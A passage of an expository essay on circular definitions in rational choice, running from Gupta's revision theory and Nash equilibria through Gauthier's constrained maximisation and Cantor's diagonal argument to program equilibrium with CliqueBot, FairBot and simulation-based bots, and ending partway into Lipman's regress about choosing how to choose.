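In the theory, a guess is a hypothesis h, and the revised guess δ(h) is the set of things that satisfy the definition when we assume h. The series h, δ(h), δ(δ(h)) and so on is a revision sequence. A hypothesis is reflexive if repeated revision eventually leads back to it. A fixed point is a reflexive hypothesis that returns after one revision. A definition is finite if, however we interpret the other words in it, there is some number of revisions that turns every starting hypothesis into a reflexive one.

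For finite definitions, Gupta counts a statement as valid if it is true under every reflexive hypothesis. In the example, the only reflexive hypothesis is that a alone is G, so "a is G" and "b is not G" are both valid.

Not every circular definition settles like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) applies the method to the liar and the truth-teller, the two sentences that Gaifman compared with Adam's decisions. If we guess that the liar is true, we must revise the guess to "not true", then back to "true", and so on forever. The truth-teller keeps whichever value we give it first.

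The liar's flipping does not produce a contradiction, because Gupta's rules of inference keep track of the stage of revision. The liar can be true at stage 3 and not true at stage 4. If an object satisfies the defining condition at one stage, we may infer that it is G at the next, and if it is G at one stage, we may infer that it satisfied the condition at the stage before.

### Best replies to rational acts

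Gupta credits André Chapuis with showing that finite circular definitions can support theories of rational choice for certain games. Under the definition, an act is rational if and only if it is a best reply to the other players' rational acts.

Bruni shows how the circularity arises with the example of Alice, whose employer pays her for every "like" she places on clients' websites. Working alone, she should place as many as she can. Then the employer pairs her with Bob and pays them both more when their ratings agree. What is rational for Alice now depends on what is rational for Bob, which depends on what is rational for Alice.

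Suppose there are two players and each always has a single best reply. A guess consists of one act for each player, and a revision replaces each player's act with the best reply to the other's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to either act. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ, so the first player's best reply is to copy the second, and the second's is to do the opposite of the first.

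For a game with two stable answers, Bruni (2018), in *Course notes on finite games and rational choice*, alters the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma so that silence becomes the best reply to silence:

| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −5, −5 | −3, −10 |
| Stay silent | −10, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each prisoner now does best by doing whatever the other does. The next table shows the revisions in all three games, with the first player's act listed first.

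| Game | First guess | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate, cooperate | defect, defect | defect, defect | defect, defect | defect, defect |
| Altered dilemma | silent, silent | silent, silent | silent, silent | silent, silent | silent, silent |
| Altered dilemma | confess, confess | confess, confess | confess, confess | confess, confess | confess, confess |
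| Altered dilemma | confess, silent | silent, confess | confess, silent | silent, confess | confess, silent |
| Matching pennies | heads, heads | heads, tails | tails, tails | tails, heads | heads, heads |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every guess leads to mutual defection after one revision, so a circular definition can give a definite answer. That doesn't show the answer is right, and this one is open to dispute because each revision holds the other player's act fixed, as a causal theorist does. Revision therefore recommends defection even to exact copies, who would cooperate if they compared V(π, π).

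In the altered dilemma, two guesses are stable and the other two swap forever. The swapping happens only because both players revise at once. If they took turns, the guess "confess, silent" would settle immediately. Both players would stay silent if the first player revised first, and both would confess if the second did. But the definition doesn't specify who should go first.

Both prisoners would prefer the silent outcome, where each loses 2 instead of 5. Bruni points out that the test for stability never compares the two outcomes, because it covers only cases where one player switches and the other does not. We could add a rule that players choose the stable outcome that is best for everyone. That rule would pick silence, but it amounts to comparing outcomes along the diagonal, and someone who allows that comparison needs a reason to restrict it to stable outcomes. Without the restriction,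 the comparison would also favour cooperation in the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

Matching pennies has no stable guess. The four possible guesses form a single cycle, so all four are reflexive, and no statement about which side a player should show is true under all of them.

The half-payment offer also leads to a cycle, although only one agent is choosing. If we guess that one of a₀ and a₁ is rational, the other is the best reply, so the guess alternates between them, like the truth value of the liar sentence.

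Such a cycle doesn't show what probability to give each act. The guess is a₀ half the time, and choosing a₀ with probability 1/2 is the only ratifiable policy when the second run of the program uses its own random numbers, but this match is a coincidence. If the payoff of a₀ were 0.9 instead of 1/2, the cycle would be the same, while the ratifiable policy would be to choose a₀ with probability 0.9. Allowing guesses about probabilities doesn't help much either. Unless the guess is already exactly right, the best reply is to choose one of the two acts for certain, and the flipping begins again.

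### Equilibria, ties and mistakes

If no player ever faces a tie between best replies, a guess is a fixed point exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. Bruni proves this in two steps. If revision leaves a guess unchanged, each act is the best reply to the other, so neither player would gain by switching alone. If revision changes the guess, at least one player would gain by switching, so it isn't an equilibrium. Bruni and Sillari (2018), in *A rational way of playing*, credit Gupta with first connecting revision to Nash equilibrium in games of this kind.

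Bruni's course notes conclude that every two-player game without ties has such an equilibrium, but matching pennies is a counterexample. The definition of a rational act contains no negation, so adding acts to a guess can only add acts to the revised guess. The argument then uses a standard theorem that any rule with this property has a fixed point. But the theorem allows guesses that contain no acts, so the fixed point may be the empty guess. If no act is rational, then no act is a best reply to a rational act, so revision leaves the empty guess unchanged in every game.

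In matching pennies, the guess that all four acts are rational is also a fixed point, since each act is a best reply to one of the other player's acts. The players can't use either fixed point to decide what to do. We can exclude both by requiring a guess to include exactly one act for each player, but then the theorem no longer guarantees a fixed point.

Ties cause another difficulty. In this game from the course notes, the first player chooses a row and the second a column:

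| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 2 |
| a₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |

Both (a₁, b₂) and (a₁, b₃) are equilibria. The second player gets 2 in either case and so is indifferent between them, but the first player prefers (a₁, b₂).

Game theorists often deal with such cases by asking what would happen if players occasionally made mistakes. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's act is still a best reply when all players have some arbitrarily small chance of performing any of their other acts by accident. Suppose the first player means to choose a₁ but chooses a₂ with probability ε. Then b₂ is worth 2 − ε to the second player and b₃ is worth 2 − 2ε, so b₂ is better however small ε is. Only (a₁, b₂) is trembling-hand perfect.

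Bruni and Sillari adapt this idea to extend revision theory to games with ties. They prove that in two-player games, the trembling-hand perfect equilibria are exactly those with a certain property in revision theory. To cover games in general, they represent players' expectations by a lexicographic rule, in which later considerations only break ties left by earlier ones.

Requiring stable answers to survive small mistakes eliminates some of them, but in the altered dilemma both survive. Staying silent is the best reply to a partner who intends to stay silent only if that partner confesses by accident less than 1/6 of the time, while confessing is the best reply to a partner who intends to confess as long as that partner accidentally stays silent less than 5/6 of the time. Silence has the higher payoff but confession is safer, so two sensible ways of choosing between the stable answers disagree.

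Bruni and Sillari also use revision to formalise a procedure that chooses by risk and compensation. The framework can evidently accommodate further standards like these, but the circular definition does not supply them.

### Revisions that never repeat

In a finite game, the agent can always find out what the revisions do. If one player has n acts and the other has m, there are only nm possible guesses, so some guess must recur within nm revisions.

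With infinitely many acts, the revisions may never repeat. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and a player wins a prize if their number is exactly one higher than the other player's. The best reply to any number is the next one, so revision turns "0, 0" into "1, 1", then "2, 2", and so on.

Knowing in advance whether a definition is finite would be useful, but Gupta proved that no method can determine this for every circular definition in the language of arithmetic. His proof uses the problem of deciding whether a formula is provable, but Turing's halting problem would also work. For any program, we can write a circular definition whose revisions, starting from the empty set, produce {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on. Another clause in the definition empties the set once it contains a number n such that the program halts within n steps. The revisions therefore repeat if the program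 halts, and the sets keep growing if it runs forever. A method for recognising finite definitions would let us determine whether any given program halts, and no method can do that.

The theorem is not a problem for using revision in finite games. Large classes of definitions are also known to be safe. For example, Gupta reports Maricarmen Martinez's result that a definition in ordinary first-order logic is always finite if it uses only identity, names and one-place predicates.

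When revisions go on forever, revision theorists can continue the sequence past all its finite stages. One rule Bruni describes forms the next guess from whatever has stayed in the set from some stage onwards. In the game of naming numbers, no number stays in the set permanently, so the next guess is empty, and further revision leaves it empty.

### Choosing a starting point

Different starting guesses can lead to different answers, so we need a way to decide which answers to accept. Bruni considers two. One is to always start from the empty set, on the grounds that it represents complete ignorance. The other is to try every starting guess and accept only the answers that all of them eventually lead to.

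The first proposal is no use for rational choice as defined here, because the empty guess never changes, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The second gives the expected answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma, provided that each guess names one act per player. It gives no recommendation in the altered dilemma or matching pennies. Bruni doubts that we should expect unconditional verdicts from either proposal, because a circular definition only shows what follows from a guess.

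An older approach avoids guessing. Saul Kripke proposed in 1975 that some sentences about truth are neither true nor false. We start with every sentence about truth undecided, then decide only those whose value follows from what we have already decided. When nothing more follows, we have the least fixed point, which is the fixed point that decides as few sentences as possible.

In Gupta's example with a and b, this process leaves both cases undecided, because whether a is G depends on whether a or b is G, and neither is decided at the start. Revision reaches the same answer from every guess. Gupta notes that the difference remains even with the supervaluation version of Kripke's method, a more generous version that accepts whatever is true on every way of filling in the undecided cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar comparison with three sentences that refer to one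 another's truth. Revision gives all three stable values, as informal reasoning does, while most three-valued theories leave them without any.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the basic version of Kripke's method oddly rules out cooperating without settling whether defecting is rational. Cooperating is not a best reply to anything, so we can immediately decide that it is not rational for either player. Defecting is rational for one player if some act is rational for the other. But the only act left for the other is also defecting, which is rational if defecting is rational for the first player. Each claim is supported only by the other, so both remain undecided, like the truth-teller.

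We can repair this by assuming that each player has exactly one rational act, since defecting then follows by elimination. Revision seemed to do better only because its guesses had this assumption built in. Its advantage in Gupta's example is more impressive, because there it covered every possible guess, including the empty one.

### Goals that are fixed points

The fixed points so far have come from a definition of rationality, but an agent can also have a fixed point as its goal, as *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) shows. The paper describes a decision by a function p, called a context, that assigns an outcome to each act. It represents the agent's goal by a higher-order function, which takes the whole context as input and returns the acts that meet the goal. One such function is utility maximisation, which takes the value of each act and returns the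 acts with the highest value. Another returns the context's fixed points, the acts x for which p(x) = x.

The example comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. Three judges vote for A or B, and the majority decides. The first judge doesn't care who wins but wants to have voted for the winner. If the other two both vote for A, A wins whatever the first judge does, so p(A) = p(B) = A and the first judge should vote for A. If the other two split, the first judge's vote decides the contest, so p(A) = A and p(B) = B, and either vote will do.

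We could describe this judge as an ordinary maximiser by assigning a utility of 1 to voting for the winner and 0 to voting for the loser. But we would first have to work out who wins after each possible vote. Hedges and colleagues prefer to have the judge do this within the model, rather than leave it to an economist outside the model.

A judge's goal of voting for the winner is not circular when the other votes are given, because the judge can test each vote in turn. It becomes circular if all three judges have this goal, because each judge's context then depends on how the others choose. Everyone voting for A is stable, and so is everyone voting for B, and the judges cannot use their shared goal to choose between the two.

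A context may also have no fixed point, for instance if the organisers always award the prize to whichever contestant the first judge voted against. Hedges and colleagues then assume that the agent is equally satisfied with any outcome, though they allow that a modeller might choose a different convention. Their assumption is reasonable for a judge who only wanted to back the winner and now cannot. It would be a poor rule for an agent that faces the half-payment offer and looks for an act that is a best reply to itself. No such act exists, so the agent would be as content with a₁, which would earn it nothing, as with a₀.

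## Can a policy take other policies, or itself, as its input?

The policies compared so far respond to ordinary observations, such as a number or the side of a coin. But an agent may also learn how another agent makes its choices, and want to respond to that. David Gauthier based a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always performs the act with the highest expected value, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with other constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else.

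Gauthier argues that self-interested agents would choose to be constrained maximisers if they could recognise one another. Suppose a fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers, and everyone can see who they are. With the payoffs used here, a straightforward maximiser gets 1 from every encounter. A constrained maximiser gets 2 from each encounter with another constrained maximiser and 1 from every other encounter, so it averages 2r + (1 − r) = 1 + r.

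### Who counts as a constrained maximiser?

MacIntosh (1991) describes the constrained maximiser's disposition as one to cooperate "with just those like-disposed". This definition is circular, because to tell whether someone is like-disposed, we must know whether the people they cooperate with are like-disposed. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only two people, and they would cooperate with each other. If we count both as constrained maximisers, both meet the definition, because each cooperates with a constrained maximiser. If we count neither, neither meets it, because each cooperates with someone who isn't one. Both classifications are consistent, so knowing everything about how Ann and Bob behave doesn't settle whether they are constrained maximisers.

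Two constrained maximisers may both cooperate or both defect when they meet, like two programs that each cooperate if and only if the other does. Richmond Campbell complained in 1988 that two such players are ready to cooperate but no closer to a decision.

Gauthier answered a different charge of circularity. He defended constrained maximisation by arguing that a rational agent would choose it, and insisted that this argument "is not circular" because the agent chooses while treating everyone else's disposition as fixed. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what happens if other people's dispositions depend on the agent's own. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case works for a single rational agent among people who simply follow rules, but needs very demanding assumptions when two rational agents meet. Even if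 Gauthier is right about the choice, the agent still needs to know what disposition it is choosing.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds two accounts of this disposition in Gauthier's book. It could be a permanent mechanism, like a reflex, that makes an agent cooperate even when it would rather defect. Or it could be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, strong enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. MacIntosh prefers the second account because it makes cooperation voluntary, although the agent is then no longer constraining its pursuit of what it wants. Both accounts are still circular, because the mechanism has to respond to the same mechanism in others, and the preference is for cooperating with people who have that same preference.

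### No set of policies contains every response to its own members

We could try to avoid the circle by starting with a complete set of policies and specifying how each one responds to every member of the set. But if there are at least two acts, no set of policies can include every possible way of responding to its own members. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows why. Take three policies, with C for cooperating and D for defecting:

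| Policy | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against "own kind only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D |
| Own kind only | D | D | C |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how each policy responds to itself: C, D, C. Reversing each entry gives D, C, D. A policy with these responses cannot be in the table, because it differs from the first row in the first column, the second row in the second column, and the third row in the third column. We could add it as a fourth row, but we would then need a fourth column, and reversing the longer diagonal would give another missing policy.

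The general proof does not depend on the number of policies. Let P be a set of policies, and write p(q) for the act that policy p performs when it meets policy q. Suppose that P contains every function from P to the acts. One of these functions, d, is defined as follows:

d(q) = D if q(q) = C, and d(q) = C otherwise.

Since d is in P, it can take itself as input. Replacing q with d gives a contradiction: d(d) is D if d(d) is C, and C otherwise. So P cannot contain every such function. Essentially the same reasoning applies to Russell's class of all classes that do not belong to themselves.

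With n acts and m observations there are nᵐ policies. If the possible observations were the policies themselves, nᵐ would have to equal m, which is impossible when there are at least two acts. "The best of all policies" therefore needs a restriction when policies respond to policies. One option is to arrange policies in levels, so that each responds only to policies on lower levels. Another is to let policies respond to the text of other policies, and allow only policies that someone can write down.

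### Howard's metagames

Nigel Howard, a game theorist, arranged policies in levels in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was probably the first to study policies of this kind systematically. At the lowest level of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose to cooperate or defect. One level up, the column player chooses a policy for responding to the row player's act. The four possible policies are to always cooperate, always defect, imitate the row player, or do the opposite.

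This is not enough to make cooperation stable. If the row player cooperates, the column player does best by defecting. In the only equilibrium, the row player defects and the column player always defects.

At the next level, the row player responds to the column player's policy. Since there are four of these policies and two acts, the row player has 2⁴ = 16 policies. Suppose the row player cooperates against "imitate" and defects against the other three. The results are:

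| Column player's policy | Row player's act | Column player's act | Row player's payoff | Column player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| Always cooperate | D | C | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| Do the opposite | D | C | 3 | 0 |

The column player does best by imitating. The row player then gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so has no reason to switch to defecting. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, although mutual defection is still one.

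We can always work out what the players will do. The row player's policy takes the column player's policy and produces an act, and the column player's policy then takes that act and produces another. Cantor's argument doesn't apply, because no policy has to respond to policies on its own level. But the number of policies grows very quickly. If the column player could respond to the row player's 16 policies, there would be 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to do so.

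As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the hierarchy doesn't explain how the players decide which level to play on, or who should imitate and who should respond to the imitation. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, called his solution descriptive rather than normative. Gauthier wanted two agents with the same disposition to recognise each other, and the hierarchy doesn't provide this either. In a metagame, the cooperating players have to follow different policies on different levels.

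### A contract that refers to itself

A policy can respond to another on its own level if its input is the other's text. The economists Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, a paper that *Econometrica* published in 2012, work this out for contracts. One of their examples is a state that exempts another state's residents from income tax if the other state has a "reciprocal" agreement. Suppose two states each adopt this law:

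Exempt if the other state offers a reciprocal contract; otherwise do not exempt.

If "reciprocal" means "exempts us", the laws are consistent with both states exempting each other's residents and with both taxing them. Other contracts that depend on what the other party does can contradict each other. For example, if two firms each promise to charge less than the other, they cannot both keep their promises. If "reciprocal" instead means "is a contract like this one", we need to explain which contracts count as similar.

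Peters and Szentes consider adding a contract called "reciprocal" to the available contracts and stipulating that two states which offer it exempt each other. They reject this because it assumes the outcome they are trying to explain. It would also require a new special term for each kind of agreement, such as one where one state grants a full exemption and the other a partial one.

They instead give every text in a formal language its own code number, called a Gödel code. Write [t] for the code of text t. A contract takes the code of the other party's contract and returns C (exempt) or D (do not exempt). The obvious first attempt is to choose a number m and write:

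Return C if the other contract's code is m; otherwise return D.

Two states that both use this contract exempt each other only if m is the contract's own code. But changing m changes the contract's text and therefore its code, and in general no m matches.

To solve this problem, Peters and Szentes write a template with a blank, x, to fill in later. Let ⟨x⟩ be the text whose code is x, and let ⟨x⟩(x) be that text with the number x written in its blank. The template is:

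cₓ(n) = C if n = [⟨x⟩(x)], and D otherwise.

Here n is the code of the other party's contract. The template also has a code, which we can call k. Writing k in the blank gives a contract without a blank:

cₖ(n) = C if n = [⟨k⟩(k)], and D otherwise.

To find out which code this contract looks for, we work out ⟨k⟩(k). The text with code k is the template, so ⟨k⟩ is cₓ. Writing k in its blank turns it into cₖ. So ⟨k⟩(k) is cₖ, and the contract amounts to:

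cₖ(n) = C if n = [cₖ], and D otherwise.

The contract cooperates with exactly those contracts that have the same text as itself. Its text contains only the template's code, k, and instructions for calculating the contract's own code, [cₖ], from k, so [cₖ] itself does not appear in the text.

The same construction works in English. Consider the template "Exempt any state whose law results from filling the blank in ___ with its own quotation". Filling the blank with the template itself, in quotation marks, produces a law that exempts any state with exactly the same law, without using the words "this law".

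If both states adopt cₖ, each contract receives the code [cₖ] and returns C, so both states get 2. Suppose one state switches to a different contract. No two texts have the same code, so the other state's contract returns D. The state that switched gets 1 if its own contract returns D and 0 if it returns C. Neither state gains by switching, so mutual exemption is an equilibrium. Two contracts that always return D are also in equilibrium, so the construction does not guarantee cooperation.

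The players' cooperation may harm everyone else. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2015) shows that competing sellers can use contracts that depend on other contracts to act as a monopoly, and recommends prohibiting such contracts.

Cantor's diagonal argument still rules out a policy here. No contract in the language can implement the rule "Return D if the other contract returns C when given its own code, and C otherwise", even though the rule looks like a contract.

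### Kleene's theorem and program equilibrium

Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that computer programs can refer to themselves in the same way. Let f(e, n) be any calculation that takes a program's code, e, and another input, n. The theorem guarantees that some program with code e returns f(e, n) on every input n, so we can write a program as if it had access to its own code.

The proof uses the same substitution. Let s(x) be the code of the program we get by writing x in the blank of template x. Let k be the code of the template "on input n, return f(s(x), n)". Writing k in the blank of this template produces the program with code s(k), which returns f(s(k), n) on input n. So s(k) is the required e. To get a program like the reciprocal contract, let f(e, n) be C if n = e and D otherwise.

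*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. R. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, as did J. V. Howard (not Nigel Howard) in 1988. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) credits J. V. Howard with introducing the idea that Moshe Tennenholtz formalised in 2004 as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and returns an act. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots meet this condition for the same reason as the reciprocal contracts.

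A causal decision theorist can accept this argument for cooperation, because submitting a different program changes the other program's input. By contrast, Hofstadter's superrational players cooperate without being able to affect each other. But the argument about programs requires that the players can't override them later.

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce a wide range of payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can produce any pair of payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently, provided that each player gets at least 1, the most a player can guarantee when the other tries to minimise their payoff. For example, player 1 could always cooperate while player 2 cooperates with probability 3/4, which gives them 1.5 and 2.25. Each player's program defects if the other player submits a program other than the agreed one. *Formalization, Transparency, and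 Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every equilibrium in pure acts of the original game also remains an equilibrium, because players can submit programs that ignore their input. So program equilibrium, like revising a guess, can leave several stable answers.

We can write the policy that Cantor's argument showed to be missing as a program that runs the other program on that program's own text and does the opposite. If the other program is a copy of this one, it runs itself on its own text, which starts another such run, and so on forever. Game theorists therefore either allow only programs that always halt, which excludes this one, or assign a default act to any program that never produces an output.

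### Why exact matching is fragile

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a comment to one of two identical CliqueBots makes them defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. Two groups of programmers working independently would almost certainly write slightly different CliqueBots, which would also defect against each other.

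The earlier defence of policy selection relied on counting two descriptions of the same acts as one policy, but CliqueBot counts them as two. We could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, but its author would have to decide in advance which programs to include. We also can't make it cooperate with every program that behaves as it does, because Rice's theorem shows that no program can always determine what another program does by examining its text.

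Peter Danielson tried to write programs that predict the other player's behaviour instead of matching its text. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he wrote an approximation to Gauthier's constrained maximiser that cooperates with itself, though some other programs send it into an endless loop. Programs that simply run the other program to see what it does have the same weakness, because when two of them meet, each simulates the other simulating it and neither finishes.

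### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid the endless simulation by having programs search for proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, in Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers), that the other program will cooperate with it. If these axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. Each needs a proof that the other cooperates, and the other cooperates only if it also finds a proof, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. A result from logic settles the question. Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and write □P for the statement that S proves P. Löb's theorem is:

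If S proves "□P → P", then S proves P.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which we can construct in the same way as the reciprocal contract. Let L be a sentence that S proves equivalent to "□L → P". If S proves L, then S proves □L, because S can verify its own proofs, and L and □L together give P. We can carry out this reasoning within S, so S proves □L → □P. We assumed that S proves □P → P, so S proves □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so S proves L, and therefore □L and P.

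Now let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". The proof that both cooperate has four steps:

1. By the definition of FairBot, □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Combining these, □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. S can prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem S proves "A and B".

Both FairBots therefore find the proofs they need and cooperate. They don't need the same text, or even the same axioms, as long as both sets of axioms can prove these steps. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

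The result depends on which act requires a proof. If two programs each defect when they can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate, then by the same argument both would defect. Löb's theorem shows which outcome follows once the programmer has chosen what the programs try to prove, not that cooperation is the more rational of the two consistent outcomes.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but it can search all proofs up to some length and defect if it finds nothing. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, so two programs of this kind still cooperate if they search far enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a formalisation of proof-based cooperation in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The formalisation automatically writes the proofs for pairs of programs.

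FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get 3 in this case. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. To prove the part about defection, it also assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this assumption, PrudentBot couldn't prove that FairBot would defect against the defector, because inconsistent axioms would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

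PrudentBot combines quotation with a hierarchy. It refers to the other program's response to PrudentBot and to that program's response to a simpler third program. Barasz and colleagues define a general class of such programs, and require the third programs to be simpler to avoid an infinite regress. They compare this restriction to Russell's theory of types. They also look for a best program in the class, but find obstacles to some natural definitions of "best". One difficulty is that any program could face an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

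### Simulation that stops by chance

Proofs are of little use against a program that is hard to analyse, such as a large neural network. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler approach in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it passes its own text to the other program as input, runs that program, and copies its action.

If both players submit this program, each run cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise starts another run. The probability that the first n runs all start another is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1, this is about 35 per cent for ten runs and 0.5 per cent for fifty. The probability approaches zero as n increases, so the simulation ends with probability one. The last run cooperates, the run that started it copies that act, and so on back to the first. Both players therefore cooperate with probability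 one.

This recursion is not strictly well-founded, because an endless chain of simulations is possible. But such a chain has probability zero, so the players can ignore it when they calculate expected values.

The small chance of cooperating immediately gives an opponent something to exploit. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs used here, the opponent expects

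1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff increases with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which gets it 2. An opponent that always defects gets only 1 + 2ε, or 1.2 if ε is 0.1. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies the other player's previous move.

Programs that rely on different repairs can still cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. When FairBot meets the simulating program, the simulating program cooperates whenever FairBot does, because it either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will. So if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem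 such a proof exists. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the simulating program occasionally cooperates even with a program that always defects. PrudentBot and the simulating program cooperate if PrudentBot requires only that its opponent defect against such a program with probability at least 1 − ε. CliqueBot still defects against all of them.

### More than two players

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the method to games with more than two players. With three players, a program may need to simulate both of the others, and each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. If ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one, so the simulations can multiply forever.

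In their version, each program first draws a random number of time steps, T. If T is 0, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs at earlier steps and controls their random numbers so that they start with smaller values of T. No chain of simulations can then be longer than T, and the programs halt with probability one. The average running time can still be infinite because the programs repeat the same simulations, but it becomes finite if they store and reuse the results.

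If all the programs can read a shared sequence of random numbers, they can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Without a shared sequence, they cannot always do this. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If pirate 1 defects, he gets 14 unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9.

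Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, and uses its random numbers so that each simulation shows it either defecting at every step or never defecting. The other two pirates' programs simulate it separately, with different random numbers. Each simulation shows a defection with probability 3/4, so both pirates hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then expects 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. If the other pirates defect in response instead of hiring lawyers, he still expects about 10.66. With shared random numbers, both simulations would show the same defection, and the two pirates would hire lawyers together.

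Cooper and colleagues prove that programs based on simulation cannot sustain all of Tennenholtz's equilibria without shared random numbers. Exactly which equilibria these programs can sustain is an open question.

### Reading programs approximately

In some recent work, a large language model reads the other player's program, replacing exact matching, proof and simulation. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how well language models play when they can see each other's source code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a policy as a program, then repeatedly revises it to respond better to the other player's program. After each attempt, the model receives the payoffs and the results of tests of whether the code runs correctly. Lin and colleagues report that this works in several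 simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents must cooperate to collect food.

The method resembles revising a guess, because each new program is an attempted best reply to the last one, so it can have the same problems of multiple stable answers and endless cycles. Unlike CliqueBot, a language model can recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing. But it can also misread a program, so a player that relies on it loses FairBot's guarantee of never cooperating with a defector.

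## Does choosing a way of choosing lead to an infinite regress?

When two players submit programs, each program picks an act, but each player has to pick the program. If the player needs a good method for picking it, the player seems to need another method for choosing that one, and so on. This regress assumes that an act is rational only if it comes from a rationally chosen procedure, and that choosing a procedure is itself an act. Together, these assumptions imply that nobody can make a rational choice without having already made infinitely many. Gaifman's levels of norms don't solve the problem, because nothing selects the norm at the highest level.

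### A bet on a digit of π

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) begins with a case that the statistician L. J. Savage described in 1967, in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know, and the digit follows from the definition of π. To comply with the theory, the bettor would have to calculate the digit, even if this cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox."

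Suppose the prize is $10. A guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, so it is worth $1. If the calculation costs $20, the bettor loses $10 by doing it and should guess instead. But to make this comparison, the bettor must know what the calculation would cost. Finding that out also takes effort, and the bettor may not know how much.

Economists face the same difficulty when they assume that people use the best procedure, given the time and effort that thinking takes. If people are too limited to find the best act, it is odd to assume that they can find the best procedure.

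### A prime number and $100

In Lipman's example, an agent can take $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, so in one sense it has all the information it needs. Lipman represents its ignorance by letting it treat both answers as possible states of the world, although one is logically impossible. In this model, thinking means ruling out impossible states.

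Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the number being prime. The gamble is worth 0.4 × 200 = $80, so the agent should take the $100 if those are its only options. But it could test the number first and gamble only if the number is not prime, which is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = $140 before subtracting the cost of the test.

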